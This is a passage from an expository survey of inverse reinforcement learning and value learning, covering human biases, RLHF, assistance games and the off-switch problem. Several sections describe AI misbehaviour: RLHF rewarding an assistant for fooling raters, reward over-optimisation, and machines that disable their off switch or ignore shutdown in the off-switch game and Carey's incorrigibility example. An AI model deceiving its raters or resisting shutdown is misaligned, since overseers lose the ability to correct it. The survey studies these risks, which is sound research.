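More recent models explain errors by limits on what people can think about. In *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues, 2025), a simulated driver chooses which objects on the road to keep in mind and then plans as if nothing else were there. The driver is more likely to include an object if it improves the plan, but each object takes one point of effort. The driver may also habitually notice or ignore certain things. Someone who learned to drive in southern California, for instance, may pay little attention to ice.

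Suppose noticing an icy patch beside some traffic cones would improve her expected score by 4, and noticing one beside parked cars would improve it by 30. If her bias against noticing ice is −10, the patch by the cones scores 4 − 1 − 10 = −7 and the patch by the cars scores 30 − 1 − 10 = 19, so she will almost always overlook the ice by the cones and notice the ice by the cars. With a bias of −100, she overlooks both.

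An algorithm that assumes the driver is paying full attention has to explain her driving onto ice some other way. To give standard IRL a favourable test, Banerjee and colleagues supplied the true reward and let the algorithm add a bonus for driving on ice and adjust the discount factor and the amount of randomness. The best fit was still poor. The original driver crossed two icy patches about equally often, but the fitted driver mostly crossed just one and sometimes failed to reach its destination.

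When the model included attention, the researchers accurately recovered the drivers' biases about ice and cones. They did less well for parked cars, because the penalty for hitting one is so large that drivers notice parked cars whatever their bias. They then placed 215 simulated drivers in ten traffic scenes recorded by Waymo, a self-driving car company, and recovered each driver's biases from twelve minutes of driving. In all these tests, the researchers gave the algorithm the reward, so it had to infer only the bias. Banerjee and colleagues leave to future work inferring both together and testing the method on human drivers.

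### Foresight that varies

In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026) used human data from two computer games. In one, 52 people guided a pedestrian across a busy road, and in the other, 47 people overtook cars on a highway. The researchers adapted adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL) by training several policies on one shared reward. Each policy adds up rewards over a different number of steps and uses a learned estimate for the rewards after that. A separate network weights the policies according to the situation, so the model can look further ahead in some situations than in others.

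The table gives the share of people's actions that each method predicted correctly in episodes it had not trained on:

| Method | Crossing the road | Overtaking |
|---|---|---|
| Standard AIRL | 54.9% | 62.9% |
| One fixed limit on foresight | 61.0% | 65.4% |
| Foresight that varies by situation | 64.7% | 71.8% |
| Behavioural cloning | 68.9% | 79.4% |

Varying the foresight helped in both games, but behavioural cloning, which copies actions without inferring a reward, still predicted best.

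The new model also had little effect on the inferred reward. The rewards it inferred had an average correlation with those from standard AIRL of about 0.75 in the crossing game and 0.86 in the overtaking game. Two training runs of the same method agreed only about that well, or slightly better. The standard reward may already have been roughly right, or both methods may have made the same error. We can't tell which, because nobody knows the players' true rewards.

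### Learning the bias from data

Nobody has a complete list of human biases, and an algorithm that assumes the wrong one can reach absurd conclusions about what a person wants. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) describes a student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks and still finishes late. The student probably underestimated the work. An algorithm that assumes the student was impatient might instead infer that they enjoy writing late into the night, and an AI assistant acting on that inference might delete the draft so that the student could enjoy writing it again.

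Shah and colleagues tried to learn a person's planner, the rule that turns wants into actions, from data. Different pairs of planner and reward can produce the same behaviour, so they had to assume that a person plans the same way on similar tasks. They also assumed either that the person's reward is known for some of those tasks, or that the person plans nearly optimally.

Their planner was a neural network that takes a map and the rewards on it and produces a policy. In the version with some known rewards, they trained the network on 7,000 maps to reproduce a simulated person's behaviour. They then kept the network fixed and adjusted the rewards on 1,000 new maps until its output matched what the person did. In the other version, they first trained the network to plan optimally, then adjusted the network and the rewards together to fit the person's behaviour.

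They tested both versions on twelve kinds of simulated person, including short-sighted, impatient and overconfident ones. They scored each inferred reward by the percentage of the maximum true reward a machine would collect by planning with it. Networks that assumed optimal behaviour averaged 67%, and those that assumed Boltzmann rationality averaged 80%. Learning the planner raised the average to about 90% with some known rewards and 86% without them.

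But the network was not very good at planning. When the simulated person was optimal, an exact planning algorithm scored 98%, while the learned planners scored about 87% and 86%. The exact algorithm scored only 9%, though, when the person made random errors that it didn't allow for. Shah and colleagues conclude that, at least until networks plan better, researchers need to combine learning with what they already know about human biases.

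The assumption of near-optimal planning was essential. When the researchers trained the network and the rewards together without first teaching the network to plan well, the inferred rewards scored about 3%. Yet this version predicted an optimal person's actions on altered maps better than any other, getting 72% right. An algorithm can therefore predict behaviour well in new places and still have learned almost nothing about what the person wants.

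### Several people, none of them optimal

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for inferring reward functions without describing people's biases. The method requires only a limit on how far each person's behaviour falls short of optimal. It keeps every reward function under which each person's behaviour stays within their limit.

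Suppose two colleagues can each take the motorway, which takes 20 minutes, or the scenic river road, which takes 25. Both value the scenery at x minutes a trip, but one always takes the motorway and the other always takes the river road. Suppose we also know that neither loses more than the equivalent of two minutes a trip by choosing badly. The river driver loses 5 − x, so x is at least 3. The motorway driver loses x − 5, so x is at most 7. We now know that x is between 3 and 7, even though we don't know which driver is making the mistake, and data from more people can only narrow that range further.

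In a test on a grid with 20 shortcuts, each simulated person knew only one. As the number of people rose from one to twenty, the average error in the inferred reward fell from 0.389 to 0.043. The error of maximum entropy IRL stayed near 0.55 because it tends to assign high rewards to whatever people do most often, and with twenty people, nineteen ignored any given shortcut.

But to set a limit on how far someone falls short, we already need to know something about what they want. If scenery is worth only two minutes to the river driver, the driver loses three minutes a day, and our limit of two rules out the true reward. When nobody knows the limits, the researchers suggest tuning them by trial and error. A reward that is the same everywhere satisfies any limits, so they also need a way to choose among the remaining rewards. They pick the one under which the demonstrators do best compared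 with a policy known to be poor.

### People who are still learning

Someone may also choose badly because they are new to a task. A person finding out which films they like will watch some they don't. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi, Gould and Russell ask what an observer can infer from such a person's choices without seeing how much the person enjoyed each one.

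One of their models is a no-regret learner, whose average regret per choice shrinks towards zero. Regret is the total reward a person would have earned by making the best choice every time, minus the total they did earn. If total regret is 20 after 100 films and 200 after 10,000, for example, the average has fallen from 0.2 to 0.02.

Such a learner can't keep choosing a clearly worse kind of film at a steady rate, because its average regret would stop falling. The observer can therefore guess each time that the learner's last choice is best. These guesses repeat the learner's choices one step late. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, an observer who acts on these guesses has a total regret of at most the learner's plus 1, where the extra 1 covers the first guess.

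The observer may still learn nothing about the size of the rewards. Suppose the learner watches a thriller every night. They have no regret if thrillers are worth 1 and comedies and documentaries are worth 0, or if all three are worth ⅓. Treated as points in space, these two reward functions are about 0.82 apart, so any guess is at least 0.41 away from one of them. Watching the learner choose more thrillers would not reduce that error. Abdel Sadek and colleagues use this argument to prove that no method is guaranteed to recover the rewards of every no-regret learner. A learner who tried comedies for a month might reveal more.

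Their other model is a Boltzmann learner, who keeps making mistakes even as their estimate of the rewards approaches the truth. The observer can count how often the learner chooses each option and work backwards:

R(a) = (1/β) × [log(share of a) − average of the log shares].

If β = 1 and someone watches thrillers 50% of the time, comedies 40% and documentaries 10%, the inferred rewards are 0.61, 0.39 and −1.00. Adding the same constant to all three would fit these choices equally well.

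Early exploration distorts these shares, but less and less over time. Suppose the learner divides the first 30 nights equally between the three genres, then chooses thrillers 70% of the time. The observed share of thrillers is about 52% after 60 nights and 69% after 1,000. If the learner's estimates improve quickly enough, a hundred times as many observations reduce the observer's average error to roughly a tenth. This guarantee is weaker when the learner rarely chooses some options.

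The observer needs to know β and needs the learner to keep making mistakes, because a learner who always chose the best option would no longer reveal how much worse the others are. The guarantee also assumes that the learner's estimates approach the true rewards. That assumption would fail for people who came to prefer a symbol worth 7.5 cents to one worth 25 cents, if money was all they wanted.

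### Language models as the behavioural model

Each of these models covers only a few kinds of mistake. A language model learns from a vast amount of writing about people, so it might work as a more general model of behaviour. We could describe a situation and a possible set of wants, have the model predict what someone with those wants would do, and compare the prediction with what the person did.

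This works only if the language model expects people to make the mistakes they actually make. In *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025) asked several models from 2024 to predict which gamble a person would choose in 9,831 problems, each of which at least 15 people had answered. When OpenAI's GPT-4o reasoned step by step, its predictions correlated at 0.94 with always taking the gamble that pays more on average, while people's real choices correlated at only 0.48 with that rule. GPT-4o's predictions correlated at about 0.61 with the real choices. When the researchers asked it to predict the choices of monkeys instead, its answers were less rational and closer to what people had chosen.

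Always choosing the option with the highest average payment is a strict standard of rationality. Someone who prefers £5 for certain to an even chance of £11 may simply dislike risk, but a model that predicts everyone will take the gamble will still misjudge what that person wants. Training on records of human choices can help. Liu and colleagues cite earlier work in which a language model trained on this dataset predicted choices about as well as simple machine learning models.

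They also asked the models to infer people's preferences from their choices, using 47 cases from an earlier psychology experiment. GPT-4o's inferences correlated at 0.97 with those of human judges. But psychologists have found that people also treat others as more rational than they are, so a language model can agree with human judges while both are wrong. The same problem affects Evans and colleagues' use of human judges as a standard, and they too call for an alternative.

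Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) later tested the economic choices that language models make themselves. Larger and more advanced models gave more human-like answers on tasks about preferences, but the advanced large models often gave rational answers on tasks about beliefs. A model's own choices may differ from those it predicts people will make, although Liu and colleagues got similar results when they asked for either the model's choices or its predictions. If newer models also predict that other people's beliefs will be accurate, they will wrongly attribute the effects of false beliefs to preferences.

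## Learning values through interaction

The methods described so far mostly learn from what people do by themselves. A machine can also ask questions, accept corrections and work alongside someone. This lets it present choices that the person would rarely face otherwise, and lets the person choose what to show it.

### What watching misses

The driver who buys a pastry every morning may or may not wish she didn't. Milli (2022), in *Learning Objective Functions from Many Diverse Signals*, studies such cases with a model by the economists Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer. Each item has a value c, which is what it is worth to the driver when she is calm, and a temptation t. At the counter she buys whichever item has the highest c + t. The evening before, she values a visit to a café at

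(highest c + t on the menu) − (highest t on the menu),

so a tempting item can make a menu worse. Here are two drivers who behave identically at the counter:

| | Fruit | Pastry | Value of a café with fruit only | Value of a café with both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regrets her pastries | c = 3, t = 0 | c = 1, t = 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Is happy with them | c = 1, t = 2 | c = 3, t = 2 | 1 | 3 |

For both drivers, fruit has a total of 3 and the pastry a total of 5, so both always buy the pastry. When asked the evening before, however, the driver with regrets prefers the café that sells only fruit. Milli proves that any record of what someone consumed could also have come from a person whose calm ranking of those things is exactly the reverse.

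We can learn the driver's calm ranking by asking her to compare menus. Ten items make 1,023 possible menus, but a menu's value depends only on the item with the highest total and the most tempting item, so there are at most 55 different values to sort. This method requires her to foresee how tempted she will be. We could also learn her calm ranking by watching her choose a café in advance, but we might wait years for her to face a choice that reveals it.

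People can also make their behaviour more informative if they know a machine is learning from it. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a woman and a robot who make office supplies. A paperclip is worth x to her and a staple is worth 1 − x, and the robot considers every x between 0 and 1 equally likely. She makes two items while the robot watches. The robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each.

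Suppose a person values a paperclip at 0.52 and a staple at 0.48, and a robot that knows only that the two values add up to 1 watches what she makes before making more for her. If she ignores the robot, she makes two paperclips, worth 1.04, instead of one of each item, worth 1. The robot learns only that she values a paperclip at more than 0.5, estimates the value at 0.75 and makes 90 paperclips, which are worth 46.8 to her. If she makes one of each instead, the robot infers that she values them equally and makes 50 of each, worth 50. She gives up 0.04 on her own items and gains 3.2 on the robot's. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) normally assumes that people act as if nobody were learning from them, but a person who wants to help the robot learn may act differently.

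A machine shouldn't necessarily assume that people are teaching it. Milli reanalysed an experiment in which researchers had asked some people to teach a reward through their moves in a simple game. An algorithm that assumed these people were only trying to score inferred the reward at least as accurately as one that assumed they were teaching. About 30% of the people asked to teach behaved more like people who were simply playing.

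### Every signal as a choice

A push, a spoken instruction and a press of the off switch look like very different kinds of evidence. Hong Jun Jeon, Smitha Milli and Anca Dragan treat all of them alike in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*. To interpret a signal, we have to specify the options the person was choosing from and what the robot would do under each option, which they call the grounding. The Boltzmann formula then applies:

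P(signal) ∝ exp(β × reward of the behaviour that the signal leads to).

Suppose a robot is bringing a woman coffee, which is worth 3 to her, and every ten seconds of waiting costs her 1. The quickest path crosses a rug. The robot gives equal probability to two possibilities, that a robot on the rug costs her 3 and that she doesn't mind. Its possible behaviours have these values:

| Behaviour | If she minds | If she doesn't |
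|---|---|---|
| Cross the rug (10 seconds) | −1 | 2 |
| Clip a corner of the rug (15 seconds) | −1.5 | 1.5 |
| Go round (20 seconds) | 1 | 1 |
| Stop at the edge, with no delivery | 0 | 0 |

In a comparison, the robot shows her two paths, one across the rug and one round it, and she picks the second. With β = 1, she gives that answer with probability 88% if she minds and 27% if she doesn't. By Bayes' theorem, the probability that she minds rises from 50% to 77%.

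When a person corrects a robot, the options she chooses from are implicit. As the robot heads for the rug, she could leave it alone, push it a little or push it a lot. The grounding turns a push into a path by smoothly bending the robot's planned path through the point she pushed it to. Suppose a small push makes the robot clip the corner of the rug and a large one sends it round. The probability that she gives a large push is 82% if she minds the robot crossing the rug and 19% if she doesn't, so after a large push, the probability that she minds rises to 82%.

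If she switches the robot off at the edge of the rug, she has chosen to stop it rather than let it cross. She would do this with a probability of 73% if she minds it crossing and 12% if she doesn't, so seeing her do it raises the probability that she minds to 86%. This is the strongest evidence of the three because she gives up the coffee by stopping the robot.

These conclusions depend on the robot correctly identifying the options she had. If it assumes that she could also have redirected it round the rug, switching it off looks like an odd choice whether or not she minds, and the probability that she minds is only 73%. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* acknowledges that the robot may get the options wrong whenever people don't choose from an explicit list.

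The same approach can help a machine choose which kind of feedback to request. In simulations by Jeon and colleagues, demonstrations were the most informative when the algorithm knew little about the reward, and comparisons became more informative later, for refining its estimate.

### Training a reward model on comparisons

Some tasks are easy to recognise but hard to demonstrate. Nobody can show a one-legged robot how to do a backflip, but anyone can say which of two attempts looks more like one. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, used such judgements to train a reward model, a network that predicts how highly people would rate a piece of behaviour. They relied on the Bradley–Terry formula, which dates from 1952:

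P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))].

Here r(A) is the total reward that the network assigns to clip A. The formula is Boltzmann rationality with two options and β = 1. If the network gives A a total of 2 and B a total of 1, it predicts that people will prefer A 73% of the time. When someone chooses A, training widens the gap between the totals slightly. When someone chooses B, training narrows the gap almost three times as strongly, because the network had given B a probability of only 27%. If people choose A nine times out of ten, the gap settles at ln 9, or about 2.2.

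Three processes ran at the same time:

1. The agent practised, using reinforcement learning to increase the reward that the network predicted.
2. The system picked pairs of clips of the agent's behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and a person said which was better.
3. The network adjusted its rewards to fit all the comparisons so far.

The simulated robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, which took a person less than an hour. On a set of standard robot tasks, an agent trained on 700 comparisons nearly matched one trained on the true reward. Results on Atari video games were more mixed, and the agent trained on human feedback never got past the first level of Qbert.

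Raters could also say they were unable to compare two clips. The algorithm discarded those answers, so its reward model ranked every pair of clips, including pairs the raters could not compare.

Developers of language models now use the same method with written answers in place of video clips. This is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) describes as part of the dominant way to train general AI assistants. A typical 2026 version first trains a reward model on people's choices between pairs of answers. The language model then writes several answers to each prompt, the reward model scores them, and training makes the answers with above-average scores more likely.

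### Raters with predictable biases

The Bradley–Terry formula treats raters' mistakes as random, but many are predictable. In one experiment, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman told people about Linda, an outspoken woman who cares deeply about social justice. Most people judged it more probable that she was a feminist bank teller than that she was a bank teller, which can't be right because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. A reward model trained on such judgements will learn to score the wrong answer higher.

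Tiffany Horter and colleagues propose a remedy in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*. A language model estimates the probability D that a bias influenced a rater's choice, and each comparison then gets its own β:

β = 1 / (1 + exp(k(D − T))),

where T is a threshold and k sets how sharply β falls around it. With T = 0.5 and k = 10, a choice with D = 0.1 gets a β of 0.98, and one with D = 0.9 gets 0.02. A comparison with β near zero has almost no effect on the reward model.

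They tested this on questions designed to trigger 29 kinds of bias. Before training, the language model gave the right answer 42.4% of the time. They then trained it on simulated ratings, many of which preferred the biased answer:

| Ratings that preferred the biased answer | Right answers with β fixed at 1 | Right answers with varying β |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| 3 in 4 | 1.8% | 67.6% |
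| 5 in 6 | 1.8% | 53.5% |

Other fixed values of β did no better, and the Bradley–Terry formula explains why. If three in four ratings favour the biased answer, the best fit scores it ln 3 / β higher than the other answer. Changing β changes the size of that lead but never reverses it. With the values in the example above, however, each unbiased rating has about fifty times the influence of a biased one, so a single unbiased rating can outweigh three biased ones.

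How much the method helps depends on how well the language model detects bias. For the kinds of bias the model recognised more than 85% of the time, the share of right answers was over 80 percentage points higher than with a fixed β. For those it recognised little better than by guessing, the gain was at most one point. Real raters' biases may also be harder to recognise than the simulated ones.

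These questions had right answers, but many questions about preferences do not. A system that treated the driver's choice of pastry as a bias would make the kind of normative assumption that Mindermann and Armstrong showed we can't derive from behaviour. Horter and colleagues acknowledge the risk of paternalism and apply their method only to biases that psychologists have studied extensively.

### When training exploits the reward model's errors

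A reward model is only an estimate, and optimising it hard tends to select answers that it overrates. Suppose 1,000 answers are equally good, and the reward model's scoring errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. On average, the top-scoring answer out of ten will be overrated by about 1.5, and the top-scoring answer out of all 1,000 by about 3.2. The extra searching raises the score without improving the answer, which researchers call over-optimisation.

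A reward model can produce strange behaviour if people judge only the agent's early attempts. Christiano and colleagues tried collecting all their comparisons at the start of training, when the agent was still playing badly. In the video game Pong, the resulting reward model sometimes taught the agent to avoid losing points but not to score them, so the agent kept up the same rally endlessly. Collecting new comparisons during training helps to prevent this, because raters then see the agent's new behaviour and can mark it down.

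New comparisons don't help if the raters are consistently wrong. In the 2026 experiment where three ratings in four preferred the biased answer, a model that copied the raters would have been right 25% of the time, but the model trained on the fixed-β reward was right only 1.8% of the time. Its reward model had learned the wrong ranking, so optimisation led it to make the raters' frequent error almost every time.

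Raters can also approve of work that only looks good. Laidlaw and colleagues point out that RLHF rewards an assistant for fooling them.

### Sharing a reward that only the person knows

In an assistance game, the person acts in the same environment as the machine instead of rating its behaviour. They share one reward function, which only the person knows. The machine starts with a probability for each reward function the person might have and updates these probabilities from what the person does. Its payoff is the person's actual reward, so it gains nothing by winning approval for bad work. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues add that this set-up avoids a mistake in the simplest use of IRL, where the machine adopts the inferred reward function as its own. A robot built that way, after seeing that someone wants coffee every morning, would try to get coffee for itself instead of fetching it for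 the person.

Uncertainty about the reward gives the machine a reason to ask. Suppose a self-driving car could take a woman over a bridge. There is a 75% chance that this is worth 6 to her, because it saves time, and a 25% chance that it is worth −10, because bridges frighten her. Cancelling the trip is worth 0. The car has three options:

- Drive over the bridge without asking, which is worth 0.75 × 6 − 0.25 × 10 = 2 on average.
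- Switch itself off, which is worth 0.
- Propose the bridge and let her switch it off if she objects, which is worth 0.75 × 6 = 4.5.

Proposing the bridge is worth 2.5 more than going without asking, so the car should ask as long as the question inconveniences her by less than 2.5.

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, prove a general version of this result. If the person always makes the right decision about whether to stop the machine, letting her decide is never worse for the machine than acting without asking her. It is strictly better if the machine is unsure whether its action would be good or bad for her. A machine that is certain of its reward function has no such incentive, and would disable its off switch if it expected her to make even occasional mistakes.

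### When a machine would stop deferring

The woman in the car may press the wrong button. If she does so with probability e, letting her decide is worth 4.5 × (1 − e) − 2.5 × e, which is better than driving on if e is below 36%. But if the car is 99% sure that she likes the bridge, it should ignore her once e exceeds about 1.7%. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues think ignoring a person is sometimes right, since a car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't let the child switch it off. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that, when people are not fully rational, a machine will leave its off switch working only if it is uncertain about what they want.

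Designers can't solve this by making machines as uncertain as possible. A car with no information about what its passenger wants has no basis for choosing which routes to propose. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that too much uncertainty makes a machine less useful, and that the loss is greater when the machine has more actions to choose from. They also note that the machine in their model can learn only from the person's decision. A machine that could learn about the person's preferences another way might disable the off switch, gather the information and then decide for itself.

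Even a perfectly rational person may lack information that the machine has. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, imagine an assistant that has code for deleting files. Only the user knows which operating system she has, and only the assistant knows which system the code is for. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these values:

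| | Code for the old system | Code for the new system |
|---|---|---|
| User has the old system | 3 | −5 |
| User has the new system | −1 | 5 |

If the assistant always asks but can't say which code it has, she should agree only when she has the new system, for an average result of (−1 + 5) / 4 = 1. They do better if the assistant runs code for the old system without asking and asks only about code for the new one, for an average of (3 − 1 + 5) / 4 = 1.75. If it could tell her everything it knew, it could safely leave every decision to her. But Garber and colleagues prove that partial improvements can have the opposite effect, and that giving the person more information sometimes makes the best assistant defer less often.

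All these arguments assume that the machine's set of possible reward functions includes the true one. In an example from *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017), a machine chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50. In one machine in ten, a programmer's sign error turns the −50 into +54. That machine takes the risky action and ignores any instruction to shut down, because it calculates that the risky action is better than the safe one in either case. The person therefore loses 50 one time in twenty, an average loss of 2.5, which is more than she could ever gain from the machine.

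Forcing the machine to obey the shutdown instruction raises the average result to 0.9, so the game is once more worth playing. But if the faulty machine can take a path on which the button doesn't work, it will, and the loss returns. Carey concludes that value learning is no substitute for a working shutdown button. This is a strong objection to relying on uncertainty alone, since people need an off switch most when the designers have made a mistake.

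*The Specification Trap* (2025) objects that a person may have no utility function for the machine to learn, which is a different problem from not knowing which function they have. The objection matters most for incomparable goods. If the driver can't rank a faster trip against a slightly safer one, her decision to let the car continue doesn't reveal a hidden preference, but an assistance game would treat it as though it did. The objection is weaker when the machine is about to do something she would plainly reject.

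### Building houses in Minecraft

For years, researchers could solve assistance games only in tiny worlds with about ten possible goals. Laidlaw and colleagues built an assistance game in the video game Minecraft with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. A player tries to build a particular house out of blocks, and an assistant helps without knowing what the house should look like. Both receive +1 for each correct placement or removal of a block and −1 for each incorrect one.

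A standard reinforcement learning algorithm learned to do almost nothing, probably because most of its early guesses were wrong and lost points. The researchers' algorithm, AssistanceZero, separates predicting from acting. A neural network predicts which block belongs in each place and what the player will do next. The algorithm uses these predictions to simulate sequences of moves and picks a promising one, much as AlphaZero does in board games.

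To train the assistant, the researchers also needed a model of how players behave. After three minutes, real players had finished 25% of a house. Simulated players that only maximised reward had finished about 80%, and they predicted real players' actions badly. Simulated players that imitated recordings of five people predicted actions well but had finished only 9%, because their small errors accumulated. Simulated players that combined imitation with planning had finished 26% and still predicted actions fairly well, so they were used for training.

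With this simulated player, AssistanceZero built about 26% of each house and cut the player's own building actions from 245 to 179. An assistant that had learned by imitating a human helper built only 3%. Real players rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the imitator and 4.0 for a human expert. They also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than when they built alone, and were impressed by how it learned from corrections. When a player removed a block from a wall that was too high, it removed the other excess blocks.

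AssistanceZero's results in Minecraft are good evidence that assistance games can work with an enormous number of goals. But the players had a complete blueprint, and the researchers knew exactly how to score every block. People rarely have a blueprint for what they want from a chatbot, and their goals may change during the conversation. The researchers also didn't compare AssistanceZero with full RLHF, which is hard to apply to single moves in Minecraft.

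Laidlaw and colleagues suggest training chatbots in a similar way. One language model would play a user with a hidden task, and another would judge at the end of the conversation whether the assistant had completed it. The assistant would then have a reason to ask clarifying questions and would gain nothing by fooling the user, although it could still be rewarded for fooling the judge.

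## What happens in real domains

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) has worked best where people make many similar choices, the researcher knows their options, and the consequences of each option are easy to work out. Choosing a route and buying a car both fit this description.

### Routes on Google Maps

*Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023) describes how Google researchers inferred a reward function for the world's roads from 110 million trips that people made with the app's navigation switched on. Nearly all of its 360 million parameters are separate weights for individual stretches of road, and a small neural network handles general features such as travel time, distance and road surface.

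*World scale inverse reinforcement learning in Google Maps* (Barnes, 2023) compared the app's suggested routes with trips not used for training. A suggestion counted as correct only if it matched the person's entire route. The existing method, which picked the fastest route after hand-tuned penalties for things like U-turns and unpaved roads, matched 42.8% of car trips worldwide, while routes chosen using the inferred reward matched 49.6%. The paper's reported gain of 16–24% is relative, so the 16% for cars is a rise of about seven percentage points. The 24% is for mopeds and other two-wheelers, and comes from a small set of test cities because the researchers had no worldwide data for these vehicles.

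An exact match is a strict test because the average car trip covers about 100 stretches of road. A model that got each stretch right 99.3% of the time, independently, would match only half of all trips. A less strict measure is the percentage of stretches on either the predicted or the actual route that are on both. This rose from 69% to 72%.

The choice of IRL algorithm made little difference. With the same full reward function, three of the four algorithms came within half a percentage point of one another on car trips in the test cities. The form of the reward mattered more. A simple weighted sum of features matched 45.5% of these trips, and adding the neural network and the weights for individual roads raised this to 50.3%.

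Some of those individual weights correct errors in the map rather than reflect drivers' preferences. Google's map marked a road in Nottingham as private because it has a gate, although the gate is almost never closed. Drivers used the road anyway, so the algorithm gave the gated stretch a large positive weight. This improves the suggested routes just as well as a weight based on a real preference would, but anyone who read the 360 million parameters as a description of what drivers want would be misled.

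The drivers could also see the app's directions, and some may have followed them regardless of their own preferences. Those directions probably came from the older method, so this would tend to favour that method and is unlikely to explain the gain. But it makes both percentages less reliable as measures of what drivers prefer.

Inferring a reward suited this problem better than copying a policy because trips have different destinations. A policy needs separate instructions for each destination, whereas one set of road weights works for all of them. Google can calculate the weights in advance and use an ordinary search algorithm to find the best route when someone requests it.

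### Car taxes in Denmark

Rawat and Rust describe a Danish study of lower taxes on new cars, in which Gillingham and colleagues also had to account for the used-car market. When new cars cost less, fewer people will pay the old price for a three-year-old one. The researchers therefore modelled how people trade cars as well as which ones they own, and calculated the market equilibrium under each alternative tax.

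Rawat and Rust compare this to crash-testing a policy on a computer before trying it on the public. The simulated benefits depend on people's tastes in cars staying the same when taxes change. That is plausible for a price change, but less so for a policy meant to change what people want, such as a campaign to make large cars embarrassing to own.

Both applications use the inferred reward for fairly limited purposes. Google needs it to choose routes, and the economists need it to predict purchases and compare the costs and benefits to buyers. Neither Google nor the economists need to know whether drivers wish they had different preferences.

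### Turning raw data into actions

A record of a car trip is easy to translate into states and actions because it lists the roads the driver was on and the turns they took. Most records of human behaviour are much harder to translate. In an essay on what can go wrong with IRL, Steinhardt and Evans imagine a video of two pilots flying a plane. The video jumps forward in time, and an important action may be as small as a nudge of the controls or a nod to the other pilot.

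Suppose someone attacks one of the pilots, who hits back by reflex. It isn't clear whether the blow is evidence of what the pilot values. If a researcher used standard software to label the actions in the video, the labels would determine, before IRL began, whether the blow counted as evidence. The algorithm could not correct the labels later, because its data would not include the mental processes that led to the blow.

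Even a clearly recorded action is hard to interpret if the researcher doesn't know what the person believed. Steinhardt and Evans give the example of someone who takes a drug widely known not to work. This person may believe it works, have picked up the wrong pill, or want the side effects. In another example, a person keeps forgetting their passwords and resetting them. Most behavioural models don't account for forgetting particular strings of characters, so an algorithm might infer that this person likes resetting passwords.

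Websites record clicks precisely, but a list of clicks leaves out what else the person could have clicked. *Inverse Theory of Mind Modeling for Content Recommendation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to reconstruct those options from each page's code. For example, when a shopper opens the details of an "Ocean Mist" air freshener in their basket, the model lists the other scents and the checkout button as the main alternatives and marks the unrelated items in the basket as irrelevant. It then proposes several beliefs or preferences that could explain the click.

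This is a sensible fix, since interpreting a choice under Boltzmann rationality also requires comparing it with the alternatives. But the code shows only what was on the page, and the shopper may have looked at very little of it. The method also assumes that the shopper's beliefs explain each action, so it cannot easily account for slips and habits.

### Long plans seen in part

Google's researchers could see each trip from start to finish, and the average car trip took 13 minutes. Many human plans take years, so a record of a few weeks may contain only their unpleasant parts.

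Steinhardt and Evans describe someone who spends 99 days on a boring task to achieve an important goal on day 100. A model in which the person enjoys boring tasks predicts their behaviour correctly on 99 of the 100 days. A model that includes the plan could be right every day, but if it gets the details wrong on two days, it scores 98%. An algorithm that selects rewards by how well they predict behaviour will then choose the first model's reward, which misrepresents what the person wants.

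One reply is that a person working towards a goal behaves differently in detail from someone who enjoys the work. A student preparing for an exam, for instance, skips the chapters that won't be on it. A good enough model of the student's plan should therefore eventually predict behaviour better than a model that assumes the student enjoys studying. Steinhardt and Evans accept this as reasonable but point to a case where similar reasoning failed. Linguists had good evidence that sentences have a tree structure, yet for years the programs that best predicted the next word treated a sentence as a chain of words.

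More data of the usual kind may not help. Internet companies hold long records of individuals, but only of what they do online. Such a record might show a student reading course notes every evening and omit the exam and the internship that followed.

Procrastination can also make it hard to infer what someone wants. Steinhardt and Evans simulated a woman, Alice, who has nine days to finish a tedious paper and puts it off until the last day. After six days, an algorithm that allowed only for random errors assigned a very high probability to her hardly caring about the paper. One that also allowed for hyperbolic discounting never did. A researcher with only the first week of data would have had no reason to doubt the first algorithm's result.

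### Clicks and considered wishes

Many websites and apps rank what they show by predicted engagement, meaning how likely someone is to click, reply or keep watching. This treats engagement as evidence of what people want. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare this practice to a party host who sees a guest empty a bowl of crisps and refills it. The guest may have been hoping the host would take the bowl away.

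In their model, a person has an impulsive side and a reflective side. After each post, the impulsive side wants another with probability p, and the person then carries on automatically. Otherwise the reflective side decides whether to stay. After each post there is also a probability q that the reflective side is still interested. While it is interested, each post is worth v to it on average, and afterwards posts are worth nothing. Every post also uses up time worth W. For someone who chooses to visit, the expected results are

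posts seen = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p),

benefit to the reflective side = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p).

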